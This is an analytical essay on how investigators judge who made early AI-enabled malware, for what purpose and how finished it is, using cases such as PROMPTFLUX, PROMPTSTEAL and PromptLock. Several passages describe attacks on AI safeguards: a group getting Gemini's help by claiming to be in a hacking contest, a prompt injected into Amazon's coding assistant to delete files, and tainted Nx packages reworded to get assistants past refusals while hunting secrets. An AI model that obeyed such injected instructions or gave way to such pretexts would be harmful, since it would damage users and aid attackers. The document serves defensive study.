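# Inferring the intent and maturity of AI misuse from early crude artifacts

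## What an early artifact of AI misuse is, and what it is asked to show

An artifact of AI misuse is something that a person left behind while misusing artificial intelligence, or made in order to misuse it, and that an investigator can examine. Examples include malware files, logs of what a person typed to a chatbot, posts on criminal forums and fake videos. Early artifacts tend to be crude. For example, half of a program's functions may not work, or its author may have forgotten to replace a placeholder. Security companies, AI developers, police forces and governments still have to decide what these artifacts mean, often without knowing who made them.

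Malware analysts have long read attack code for clues to its author. Language models make this harder because they can supply skill the author lacks. In January 2026 the security company Check Point revealed VoidLink, an elaborate toolkit for controlling hacked Linux machines. Check Point's analysts first thought a coordinated team had spent months building it. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) recounts how a security lapse then exposed the developer's planning files. They showed that one person had directed a commercial AI coding tool, which produced a first working version in about a week. VoidLink's polish misled experts about who had made it, so there is reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from crude code as well.

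### The vocabulary

Malware is software written to harm the people whose computers it runs on. Ransomware, for instance, locks up files so that its operators can demand payment, and an information stealer copies passwords and documents. An exploit is code that takes advantage of one particular flaw in a program, usually to get in. If the program's maker has had no chance to fix the flaw, it is called a zero-day exploit. Once inside, malware often connects to a command-and-control server, a computer the attacker uses to send orders and receive stolen data.

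A language model is the kind of AI behind chatbots. It takes in text and produces more text, including program code. Other programs can reach a commercial model over the internet by presenting an API key, a string of characters that works much like a password and identifies the account to charge. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) distinguishes these closed-weight models from open-weight ones, whose makers publish the model's internal numbers so that anyone with strong enough hardware can run it at home. The difference matters to investigators because a provider can keep records of what a customer asked and can cancel the key, whereas if criminals run a model on their own machines, only they have the records.

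An AI agent is a language model that software has connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser. A person sets a goal, and the model picks a step. The software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next one.

The phrase "AI malware" covers things that have little in common. AI-written malware is coded with a language model's help but runs without one. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), a study by the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, includes the example of FunkSec, a ransomware family that several research teams judge to be partly machine-written. AI-calling malware queries a model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, which obtains commands from an online model and executes them to collect documents from the victim's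 computer. A later example, CLOSEDQUORUM, queries four different models before choosing its next action, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). Other malware contains no AI and only borrows the name. Unit 42's collection includes cryptocurrency miners whose only link to AI was the word "ChatGPT" in the filename.

These differences affect how defenders can respond. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* reports that AI-calling malware typically carries its keys and prompts inside the file, so a provider can cripple it by revoking the key. This method does not work against AI-written malware.

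### Where artifacts turn up

Much of the raw material is on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file for many antivirus products to scan, and where researchers can search the uploads. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reported that Google's analysts found PROMPTFLUX, a program built to have a language model rewrite its code, while scanning uploads there. Such searches can turn up thousands of files, but the totals are not counts of attacks. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes a year-long hunt for API keys inside files, in which the security company's researchers found over 7,000 samples containing more than 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless leaks, according to Security Affairs. Arctic Wolf, another security company, counted over 22,000 distinct files that matched its rules for AI-related code between February 2025 and February 2026.

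Many of the people who upload such files are not attackers, so an upload is a poor sign of hostile use. Unit 42 gathered 405 AI-linked samples and searched for them in its telemetry, the records that security products send back from the machines they protect. Twelve had appeared on customers' computers. The rest were mostly demonstration code, files that companies had uploaded to test their own defences, and ordinary malware with AI branding. The telemetry covered only one company's customers from December 2024 to June 2025, so some of the other 393 may have been used elsewhere or at other times.

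AI companies have a different kind of evidence in their account records. Google's analysts saw an Iranian state group, TEMP.Zagros, ask its Gemini model for help while posing as a student with a final project. The group pasted in a script containing the address of its command-and-control server and the encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. Such records can reveal a purpose that the finished malware would hide, but each company sees only its own users.

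Forum posts are easier to find. Google's analysts list advertisements, in English and Russian, for phishing kits, malware generators and fake images meant to pass banks' identity checks. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* reproduces a forum member's post describing a deepfake set-up for the same purpose, and the company also reports cloned voices and swapped faces in live fraud. Sellers have an incentive to exaggerate, and Check Point Research adds that forums mostly show less capable actors, because people who combine real expertise with disciplined use of AI leave far fewer traces there.

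Attackers' own servers can reveal even more. Police seize some, and careless operators leave others open to the internet. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (Markovic, 2026) describes an exposed server on which Google found a system of AI agents that studied newly released software fixes, worked out the flaw behind each one, then wrote an exploit and ran it. A note in one configuration file labelled the system a "pilot", and it might have passed for a harmless trial if the server had not also held data stolen from victims. Check Point's analysts similarly saw inside attackers' control panels for ARTEX, an open-source AI agent for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counts 2,557 systems that had hosted the tool.

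Finding an artifact on a victim's machine shows that somebody used the artifact. Research prototypes are at the other extreme, because their makers announce them. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, June 2026) reports on a program that spreads from machine to machine and learns as it goes. Its makers presented it as a way to help the world prepare.

### Intent, maturity and prediction

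Whoever receives an artifact has three judgements to make. Intent is what the maker wanted it for: research, testing, sale, crime, espionage or sabotage. Maturity is how far it has progressed from an idea toward reliable operational use, meaning use against real victims without their consent. Prediction is about what will happen later with this artifact or others like it.

Google's account of PROMPTFLUX contains all three judgements. On intent, the analysts could not identify the author, but the filenames resembled lures used by financially motivated criminals. On maturity, they marked the program "experimental" because its author had disabled unfinished features and the code could not compromise a victim's network or device. They nevertheless called its technique an "early and significant indicator" of how attackers would use AI. That last judgement requires much more evidence than the file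 provides, because it depends on what other attackers want, what they can already do without AI, and how fast the models improve.

An artifact can score high on one of these and low on another. Google has also reported a zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI and planned to use widely. Google's discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack, according to its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. The exploit's purpose was plainly hostile even though the planned attack may never have happened, so it would be wrong to classify it as research just because no victims were found.

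### Why crude code settles so little

Rough code may come from a student, a beginner, a state service trying out an idea, or a professional who needs nothing better. They all write it often enough that finding some is only weak evidence of which of them wrote it.

One example is an information stealer that Unit 42 examined. It sends several requests to an OpenAI model, but none of them improves the theft. In one, the model names a technique for avoiding detection, which the program logs but never applies. The stolen data goes to an address on the same computer, where a developer would send it during a test. Unit 42 called the AI features "theater" and thought they might indicate early testing or a low-skilled author. The code fits either of these quite different explanations. The theft itself works, though, and the program could deliver the data if it had a real server address, so everything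 except the useless AI part is nearly ready.

The security company Huntress recovered something that looks even more amateurish, a script for mapping an organisation's users and computers with "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED" in its title. It still contained an example server name that a language model had evidently supplied as a placeholder. According to Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, an intruder ran the script in a real break-in within minutes of logging in, and about half an hour later brought in a fast file-transfer tool of a kind that thieves often use to steal data. Huntress takes the script as a sign that AI helps unsophisticated attackers. That may be right, but a skilled attacker in a hurry would also have had no reason to tidy it up.

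State-backed groups also produce crude tools. PROMPTSTEAL executes whatever the model returns without checking it, and Google attributes it to APT28, a Russian government-backed group that used it against Ukraine. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that MalTerminal, another early AI-calling program, had been deployed. It said the program may have been a proof of concept (built to show that an attack is possible, not to carry it out) or a tool for authorised security tests. PromptLock, ransomware that Google lists as a proof of concept, could look just as threatening to someone who had only the file.

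Prompt logs raise the same difficulty. After Gemini refused to help a China-linked group, the group said it was taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition with deliberately vulnerable targets, and got the help. Google's analysts concede that the same questions from a real contestant would have been benign.

A clumsily run attack can still succeed. Google's analysts say the AI attack frameworks now in use give up stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites Amazon executives who agree about the traces but warn that attackers can still move quickly and blend in.

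Crudeness is also limited as evidence of how well a tool will work later, because the weak part may be the model, which somebody else will improve. PROMPTFLUX's author set it to call the newest stable release of a Gemini model, so Google's own upgrades would have improved the malware if Google had not disabled it. Happe and colleagues cite cochise, a research prototype for automated hacking, whose developers reported a 16- to 25-fold improvement in success once a newer generation of models arrived.

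### The fate of a sample and the spread of a technique

A sample is one malware file, and a technique is the general method it shows, which other people can adopt without seeing the file. In an invented example, an analyst finds a script that reads a stolen mailbox and has a language model write to a colleague in the owner's style, asking for an invoice to be paid into a new account. The provider has revoked the script's API key. The script works with only one outdated mail program and has been tried on only one mailbox, which holds three test messages.

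This script will almost certainly never defraud anyone. It is far more likely that some criminal will use a language model in this way within two years, because that takes only the idea, a model and a stolen mailbox. Suppose 200 groups are able to try the technique and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Real groups read the same forums and run into the same obstacles, so their choices are not independent and the true figure would probably be lower. It could still be high even when the chance that this script defrauds anyone is close to zero.

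The two forecasts also call for different evidence. The revoked key and the outdated mail program are strong evidence against the script but hardly any against the technique. People arguing about whether to worry can easily confuse the two forecasts. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) found experts divided over how alarmed to be by the AI worm, but an expert who doubts that this worm will escape could agree with one who expects criminals to build their own.

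### Two opposite errors

Sophos complains that discussion of AI threats tends to become either hype or dismissal. For someone examining an artifact, hype means treating a demonstration as an attack. Coverage of PROMPTFLUX came close to this. Axios reported the first known case of hackers using AI-powered malware in a real-world attack and named both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, though Google had seen only PROMPTSTEAL in operations. The journalists were not solely to blame, because Google's own summary had put both under a single heading about first use. Such mistakes waste defenders' time. Markovic reports that defenders now face many machine-written exploits whose authors say they work when they do not.

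Dismissal means writing off a prototype that others soon perfect. Happe and colleagues date the first experiments with language models for hacking to 2023, when common models had little ability in security and were tedious to connect to tools. Those experiments were feeble, but by July 2026, according to the same paper's chronology, a language model had carried out an entire ransomware operation.

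Sometimes attackers use the original tool rather than an imitation of it. ARTEX became public in July 2026, according to *Test d'intrusion* (Marchive, 2026). *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (Hale, 2026) reports that the FBI dates its use in real intrusions to August at the latest, and the targets included government, energy and healthcare organisations. Because ARTEX worked from the start, it doesn't show how quickly a broken script becomes a threat. But its stated purpose, authorised testing, did almost nothing to stop other people from misusing it.

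## Establishing what the artifact does and what part AI plays in it

ARTEX plainly worked, but someone has to take most early artifacts apart to learn whether they work. A sensible order is to list the functions the author seems to have intended, find out which of them run, disconnect the model to see what still works, and then ask what the attacker would lose without the AI part. The order matters because alarming headlines tend to come from the list of intended functions, many of which may not work.

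### From intended functions to working ones

The list comes from function names, comments and any text stored in the file. This is easier than usual with malware that calls an AI model, because its author has described what they want in ordinary language in the prompts. SentinelOne's researchers found MalTerminal partly by searching files for stored prompts and having a language model sort the hostile ones from the rest.

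Such a list records ambitions, which can be inflated. IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes Slopoly, a backdoor that lets an intruder keep sending commands to a machine. The company's analysts recovered it from a ransomware attack in early 2026. Comments in the code describe Slopoly as "polymorphic", meaning that it changes its own form to escape recognition, but it cannot do that. The tool that produced it may have given each copy different names and settings, but the analysts call that standard practice among malware builders.

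An examiner finds out which functions run by checking whether anything in the program calls them, then running the program on an isolated machine. Slopoly has one unused function, named "Jitter", but the rest of the program works. It reports to its server every 30 seconds, checks for a new command every 50, executes what it receives and returns the result.

MalTerminal was built around an OpenAI endpoint, the address a program contacts to reach a model, and The Hacker News reported that OpenAI deprecated that endpoint in November 2023. If the program fails in a laboratory today, it may still have worked when its author wrote it. The examiner therefore needs to run it twice, once with the model cut off and once with a stand-in server that returns plausible answers.

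Revoking an API key does not always stop malware from using AI. PromptLock used a model on the local machine, so no provider could have cut off its access. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that the operators of PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor, can send new Gemini keys to an infected phone. Testing PROMPTSPY with a single revoked key would therefore understate its ability to keep working.

### PROMPTFLUX, a rewriter that does not rewrite

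PROMPTFLUX is a Windows script that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in November 2025. It opens a decoy installer to hide its other activity and tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. A module called "Thinking Robot" periodically prompts Gemini for code that would help the program evade antivirus software. Another function is supposed to replace the program with a rewritten version, saved where Windows will start it automatically.

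The author had commented out that last function, so the computer skips it. The program still writes Gemini's replies to a log file, but they don't change the program. The author had also limited the number of calls to Gemini, which a developer might do to control costs or avoid attention while testing. Google's analysts took the limit, like the disabled features, as a sign that the program was still in development and could not yet compromise a victim.

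If this version lost access to Gemini, its decoy and copying would still work, and only the log would stop growing.

Another version has Gemini rewrite the entire program every hour. Each new copy has to preserve the decoy, the API key and the instructions for the next rewrite. If each copy replaces the last and 95 percent of rewrites produce a working program, the chance that the program still works after a day is 0.95²⁴, or about 29 percent. At 99 percent reliability, it is 79 percent. An author could improve the odds by keeping a backup or testing each copy before replacing the old one.

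Viruses were rewriting their own code by fixed rules long before language models existed, so PROMPTFLUX's basic aim doesn't require AI. A model might produce more varied rewrites than fixed rules do, but the version with the disabled function didn't put that possible advantage into practice.

### PROMPTSTEAL, a working thief with little need of AI

PROMPTSTEAL, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team calls LAMEHUG, has far fewer functions, and they work. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* analyzes the code. The program arrived as an email attachment, and one version posed as an AI image generator. While the victim typed descriptions of pictures, a second part of the program contacted Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model hosted by the company Hugging Face. It requested commands to record details of the computer and copy documents into one folder. It then ran whatever the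 model returned and sent the results to the attacker's server.

Splunk's analysts intercepted the model's replies and found commands that use ordinary Windows tools to list system details and copy files. Without a reply the program has no commands to execute, so cutting off the model stops the theft. But the attacker could easily have managed without a model. The requests are fixed, so the attacker could have made them once beforehand, checked the resulting commands and put them in the program. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* makes this argument about several attacks from the summer of 2025, and adds that commands prepared in advance would have been more reliable and would not have left records with an AI provider.

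Splunk calls the malware unusually sophisticated and stresses that it adapts in real time. The code does little to support this, because the program makes the same requests whatever it finds on the computer. The commands it receives in reply may be worded differently between runs, which could defeat a scanner that looks for exact text. But different wording would not hide the Windows tools those commands use, which Splunk's own detection rules look for.

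In the other attacks that Wiz examined, using AI sometimes made things worse for the attacker. In July 2025 an attacker slipped a prompt into Amazon's coding assistant that told it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker got the command for starting the assistant wrong, and Amazon said the prompt did not run successfully on customers' systems. A month later, attackers used malicious versions of Nx, a widely used programming tool, to try to make AI assistants on developers' computers search for secrets. They tried several wordings to get past the models' refusals.

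Wiz's author suspects that attackers use AI for its novelty, but also considers that victims' systems may trust AI tools more than unknown programs. The second explanation fits the Nx attack better than it fits PROMPTSTEAL, because the Nx attack used AI assistants that the victims had installed themselves.

PROMPTSPY's use of a model makes more sense. The program sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, and Gemini returns the position of the next tap or swipe. Google's analysts say the program uses this to pin itself in the list of recent apps, which helps it keep running. They think its makers designed it for other tasks too. Removing the AI would take away something useful, because screens differ between phones and an author using ordinary code would have to anticipate many layouts.

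### Signs that a model wrote the code

An examiner has to infer AI's part in writing malware from the style of the code. One example is the zero-day script mentioned earlier, a Python program that gets around two-factor authentication (the second check after a password) on a popular web-based tool for managing computers. It has tutorial-style explanations throughout, detailed help menus and neatly organised code for coloured text. It also contains an invented CVSS score, which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, even though a zero-day flaw has no published score to copy.

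Google's analysts had high confidence that a model helped the criminals both find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit's style is better evidence that a model helped write it than that a model helped find the flaw. For the discovery, the analysts also cited the type of flaw, a mistaken assumption about whom to trust. Language models are good at noticing such mistakes, and conventional scanning tools tend to miss them. But people also find them by reading code, so the type of flaw is suggestive evidence at best.

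Huntress lists similar signs in the script that mapped a victim's network in June 2026. The script had five ways of finding the domain controller, the server that manages an organisation's accounts, where a human author would normally pick one or two. It printed its progress in several colours and finished by producing a web page summarising what it had found. The "FULLY FIXED" title suggests that somebody kept pasting error messages into a chatbot until the script worked. The forgotten placeholder server name was the last of the five methods, so the mistake would have mattered only if the other four had failed.

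Huntress calls the script "undeniably" AI-generated. It probably is, but "undeniably" is too strong. The malware analyst Lindsay Kaye told Zorz (2026), in *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, that tidy, uniformly formatted comments, sometimes with emojis, are signs that a model wrote the code. She also said that placeholder names often come from example code on the internet, which malware authors were copying long before chatbots. Tutorials written by people have plenty of comments too. Copied code could explain several of these signs at once, so finding them together is weaker evidence than it would be if each had a separate cause.

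Many of the signs are also easy to lose. Compiling source code removes its comments, although Kaye notes that log messages survive. IT Brew (2026) reports that a member of IBM's team considers Slopoly's mediocrity "likely temporary", because models will improve and attackers will get better at prompting them.

### How reliable the signs are

Tests of automatic detectors give some idea of the error rates. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to flag any file that a model had written or changed, even in part. They tested it on 11,773 such files, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-written files. The best versions caught 48 percent. A simpler version caught 47 percent with comments in place and 21 percent after the researchers removed them.

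A detector that misses many model-assisted files but rarely flags others can provide good evidence that AI was involved but very little that it was not. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model helped write a file, and the detector catches 48 percent of model-assisted files and wrongly flags 1 percent of others. A flag raises the chance to about 95 percent, while the absence of a flag lowers it only to about 18 percent. If the file has no comments and the catch rate is 21 percent, the absence of a flag lowers it only to 25 percent.

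Even the 95 percent depends on the file resembling the test material. When Xu and colleagues tried the detector on 19,445 files from projects created before 2022, the false-alarm rate stayed below 1 percent. But on a separate collection of code, without retraining, the best version's catch rate was only 14.5 percent at the same false-alarm setting. The detector also wrongly flagged about 17 percent of human-written lines in the older projects, so a few highlighted lines are weak evidence of AI use. None of these tests was designed around malware, whose writers have more reason than most to disguise their work.

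Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness on a larger scale in *AICD Bench*, with two million examples and code from 77 models. They judged detectors "far below practical usability", especially on unfamiliar kinds of code, code that people and models wrote together, and code designed to look human-written.

A detector can also look excellent if people test it only on AI-written code. In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) found that two specialised detectors labelled almost everything as AI-generated, so they would have seemed nearly perfect if tested only on AI-written malware. Djire's test included only 18 human-written programs, too few for a precise error rate but enough to reveal this failure. Some general-purpose chatbots did better, though their results depended heavily on the wording of the question. GPT-5-mini, the best of them when asked directly, did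 much worse when told to consider the code's vocabulary and purpose first.

*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports nearly 90 percent accuracy in identifying which of 20 models wrote a program, but every program in that test was written by one of the 20. An investigator with a file from a victim's computer cannot assume that a model wrote it, or that the model is on a known list. IBM X-Force could not tell which model had produced Slopoly.

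### Why style says little about danger

Knowing that AI wrote a piece of code does not establish what the code can do. In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models to write malicious Windows scripts from descriptions of real ones, then ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records a program's behaviour. The generated scripts often differed from the originals in their text but triggered much the same malicious events. In the median case, the two scripts shared 84.5 percent of all the events that either triggered, and in 48.4 percent of cases they triggered identical sets of events. An unfamiliar style is therefore no reason to expect a short script to be harmless. The finding may not extend to large programs, because the originals were short and the models had detailed descriptions to follow.

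Sometimes the odd style is part of the attack. CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which Russia-linked intruders used against Ukrainian organisations, contain large amounts of AI-generated filler. Comments in CANFAIL identify blocks of code as unused. LONGSTREAM, which downloads other malware, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places. Google's analysts think the attackers wanted the filler to hide the harmful code among harmless-looking code.

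Asking what unused code would do if it ran helps an examiner judge whether a program is unfinished. PROMPTFLUX was unfinished because its disabled function would have provided its main feature. LONGSTREAM's unused code doesn't suggest the same, since another daylight-saving check would add nothing to the program. An examiner who only counted unused code might conclude that both programs were unfinished.

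The zero-day script got past a security check that the tool's makers believed was sound, though it might have looked like a student's exercise. Its main limitation was that an attacker would first need a valid username and password, not its style. IBM considered Slopoly mediocre, but it still kept intruders connected to a server for more than a week. They also had other backdoors in place.

The table shows the results for the main examples. AI counts as needed if ordinary code could not easily do the same job at runtime, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

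| Function | Working? | AI needed? |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX: rewriting its own code | No, the author had disabled it | No, though a model might add variety |
| PROMPTSTEAL: collecting and sending documents | Yes | No |
| PROMPTSPY: finding its way around a phone's screen | Apparently | Probably, because screens differ |
| Slopoly: carrying out an intruder's commands | Yes | No |
| Huntress script: mapping users and computers | Yes | No |
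| Zero-day script: bypassing two-factor authentication | Yes, with a valid password | No |

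## Working out who made it and for what purpose

A spy, a thief or a security tester could use the same program to copy documents to a remote server. Analyzing the program therefore does not establish intent, so an examiner has to look at other traces, most of which the maker left by accident.

Even the location of a file can mislead analysts. Dragos, an industrial security company, has often found ordinary viruses on the computers that run industrial equipment. These viruses had infected every program within reach, including engineering updates that somebody later carried to those computers. Nobody had aimed them at a plant, and Dragos concluded from such cases that analysts need to consider what the attacker intended.

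### Six explanations for the same file

At least six kinds of project could produce crude AI malware. An academic or conference demonstration has to show convincingly that an attack is possible. Its makers will focus on the new idea, skip routine necessities such as collecting a ransom, and usually want public credit eventually. A security test may include disguises and a working command server, but it should stay within the systems of the client who agreed to it. A student exercise often looks like a research demonstration but supports fewer machines, and its code sometimes contains the students' names.

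A product for sale needs settings where each buyer can enter their own server address or wallet. A criminal prototype may have none of this yet, but its author will eventually need a way to reach victims and make money from them. A state prototype doesn't need a way to collect payment, and its author is more likely to have particular targets in mind.

These explanations can overlap. Governments pay for students' training, and criminals copy professors' demonstrations. It helps to distinguish the person who wrote a file from the person using it now.

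### Scoring a clue by what it rules out

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, thought analysts tend to settle on a likely explanation early and then collect evidence that fits it. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), he proposed a remedy called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst first lists every reasonable explanation across the top of a table, then lists the evidence down the side, including expected evidence that is missing.

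The analyst fills in the table one row at a time, judging how well a single clue fits each explanation. Heuer calls a clue's power to separate the explanations its "diagnosticity". A clue that fits every explanation equally doesn't help the analyst choose among them, just as a high temperature shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps a doctor decide between illnesses. The analyst then reads down the columns and tries to reject explanations. The best survivor is usually the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it. Before reporting a conclusion, the analyst checks which few clues it depends on and whether somebody could have faked them.

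In 2016 the security company FireEye published an analysis of IRONGATE, malware written to interfere with industrial controllers. Homan, McBride and Caldwell (2016) mentioned that the code contained the word "payload", which is common in malware, and that its author had packaged it with PyInstaller, a tool many attackers use. Both observations fit a criminal or a spy, but they fit a researcher building a demonstration equally well, since a researcher writing malware would use the same words and tools. Both rows therefore drop out of Heuer's table, because they don't help distinguish between these explanations.

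The table doesn't show how common each kind of maker is. Unit 42 found only a small share of its AI-linked samples on customers' machines, which is a reason to take research and testing seriously as explanations from the start. The table also makes it easy to count one clue twice. For example, a dummy server address and a dummy wallet may both exist because the author had not yet filled in the settings.

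### What the usual clues are worth

Upload records are often the first thing an examiner has. They can include a date, a country and an identifier that links several uploads to one person, who may be the author, a victim or a defender who found the file. Several slightly different versions from one uploader suggest that the uploader was close to the development, because a victim would normally have only the version used against them. But that uploader could be a criminal or a researcher, since both want to know whether antivirus products will catch their work. A careful criminal would test privately, but some are careless enough to upload their work.

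Software tools sometimes record the folder where an author kept the code, and authors leave nicknames, project names and jokes in their programs. These details can lead the examiner to a specific person to ask about the program's purpose. But they are easy to plant, and two unrelated groups may use the same name.

Test addresses and placeholder payment details show that a file was not ready to use on victims when its author saved it. They are therefore strong evidence that nobody is making money with that version. They are only weak evidence about who is building it, because a criminal and an academic researcher would both need dummy details to test a draft.

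Live servers are more suggestive of malicious intent, but security testers also run them, and some researchers build them to make an experiment realistic. A server's contents are usually better evidence, as with the AI "pilot" whose server also held data stolen from victims.

PROMPTFLUX's filenames included "crypted_ScreenRec_webinstall", which Google Threat Intelligence Group interprets as bait for a wide range of users, regardless of country or industry. Such bait suits a criminal who will take any victim, but a tester could use something similar on a client's staff. A lure written for a named person outside any agreed test would be stronger evidence of malicious intent.

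Stolen credentials are harder to explain as research or authorized testing. Google's analysts think PROMPTSTEAL used stolen tokens to reach its model on Hugging Face. A university team could buy that access cheaply and would risk its reputation by stealing it. A client's permission to run a test does not cover somebody else's account. This evidence depends on showing that the credentials were stolen, though, and an examiner who finds a key in a file cannot tell who owns it without asking the provider or the owner.

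Changes between versions of a tool can help show whether an attacker or a research team made it. Newer PROMPTSTEAL samples hid their code better and contacted their server in a different way. Both changes would help an attacker after defenders had caught earlier versions. A research team might also keep developing its tool, but it has less reason to spend time hiding it from people who are already looking.

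All these clues are consistent in PROMPTSTEAL's case, and it was used against real targets in Ukraine, so research is no longer a serious explanation. The stolen tokens and the live server are little help in distinguishing crime from espionage, so the examiner has to look at what the program takes. It collects documents and system details and has no means of demanding money, which fits the Russian state group Google attributed it to better than a criminal gang.

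### PromptLock

In late August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET (2025) listed seven Windows and Linux samples that had appeared on VirusTotal. The program sent hard-coded prompts to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and ran the short scripts that the model wrote in reply. These scripts searched the computer for files, copied some out and encrypted them.

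ESET knew very little about PromptLock's author, only that the uploader was in the United States, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*. ESET had not seen the malware in any attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work.

Several clues supported that view. The program seemed to lack a function for destroying files. The prompt for the ransom note contained a Bitcoin address that ESET said was reportedly linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, so a victim who paid would have sent the money to someone other than the attacker. The program also relied on a local copy of its model, which takes up about 14 gigabytes and which few victims would have running.

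The makers, a team at New York University's engineering school, then contacted ESET. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Md Raz, the lead author, told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded the program to VirusTotal during final testing. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the team had not clearly marked it as academic work.

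The paper explains most of the odd features. The team wanted to know whether a model could run a ransomware attack from start to finish on an already infected machine, so it left out infection methods. It also left out negotiation and payment, so any wallet address would do for the ransom note. In the experiments, the program sent its requests to a relay on the same machine, which passed them over a local network to a server running the model.

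The team ran the program 30 times, on a personal computer, a company server and a Raspberry Pi computer standing in for an industrial controller. Each run used a new set of files, including ten sensitive ones such as a fake tax return or a list of passwords. The program was supposed to steal files from the personal computer, encrypt them on the server and destroy them on the controller. The destruction function worked in 95 percent of the relevant runs, although ESET thought its samples lacked it. The team may have uploaded a different build from the one it tested.

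The choice of encryption also makes more sense for a laboratory experiment than for a real attack. Ready-made encryption software is easy to get, but the team had the model write its own version of a simple cipher, chosen partly because smaller models could manage it. When gpt-oss-20b did this, only one of the eight programs that ran successfully followed the cipher's specification. Raz and colleagues say an attacker could usually adjust the decryption tool to match the mistake, though in rare cases the files might be unrecoverable. An extortionist who wants victims to believe that paying will get their files back would have little reason to take that risk, but the researchers were testing how much of the attack a model could write.

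In a 3 September update to its announcement, ESET said the news supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept, and it still described the samples as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. The NYU team similarly claimed to be the first to demonstrate a complete ransomware attack run by a language model. Both claims can be true if "ransomware" describes what a program is built to do, but PromptLock does not qualify if the word requires a victim.

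When ESET discovered PromptLock, it told CyberScoop that the code looked unfinished or like a proof of concept. It had judged the program's maturity correctly and left open who wrote it, though an announcement about the "first AI-powered ransomware" was bound to leave many readers with a different impression. iTnews reported that ESET had taken PromptLock for the work of criminals, and Raz overstated the mix-up by telling the outlet that the episode proved such systems "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts".

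The team's statement that it had released "no usable ransomware samples" also needs some interpretation, since security companies had obtained samples from VirusTotal. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says that the program does not work outside the laboratory. But the paper describes a design that can use any compatible model server, so the obstacle may have been mostly the program's settings. Raz thought that real attackers were probably already building similar tools.

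### Three older cases

Bootkitty is the closest match to PromptLock. It is a bootkit, malware that starts before the operating system does, which makes it hard to detect or remove. Somebody uploaded it to VirusTotal in November 2024, and ESET (2024) identified it as the first of its kind for Linux. It displayed a welcome message at startup and replaced the system's version label with "BoB13". It also contained a drawing of its name and a list of people who might have written it. Because it altered memory at fixed positions without checking which version of Linux was running, it could crash a computer instead of taking it over.

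ESET thought Bootkitty was probably a proof of concept but said it might be an early version of criminal malware. The bootkit's message included the name BlackCat, which could have misled analysts because researchers also use that name for a ransomware gang. ESET rejected the connection because the gang calls itself ALPHV and writes in a different programming language. The person who uploaded Bootkitty had also submitted another program containing the name BlackCat, but ESET could not be sure that the two programs had the same author.

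On 2 December ESET reported that the bootkit seemed to come from students in Best of the Best, a South Korean training programme for security specialists. The students had told ESET that some samples had leaked before a planned conference talk. "BoB13" now looked like a signature. *BootKitty* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) later gave a full account and acknowledged the programme's support. The conference slides, *BOOTKITTY* (Lee and Seo), give Lee's nickname as BlackCat, so the second program was probably theirs too.

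Bootkitty came from a South Korean university project, but it was less harmless than "student project" suggests. ESET had noted that the bootkit was signed with a certificate its makers had created themselves, which Secure Boot, the feature that checks software at start-up, would normally reject. SecurityWeek's *Prototype UEFI Bootkit is South Korean University Project; LogoFAIL Exploit Discovered* reports that the project also included an exploit for getting past that check. An analyst who judged the students by the certificate alone would have underestimated them.

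In 2023 Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, described COSMICENERGY as malware that could disrupt electricity supplies by sending commands to grid equipment. SecurityWeek reports that somebody in Russia had uploaded it to a scanning service in December 2021. According to The Record, a comment in the code mentioned "Solar Polygon", which Mandiant connected with Rostelecom-Solar, a Russian security company that had received government money to train specialists and run exercises on power failures.

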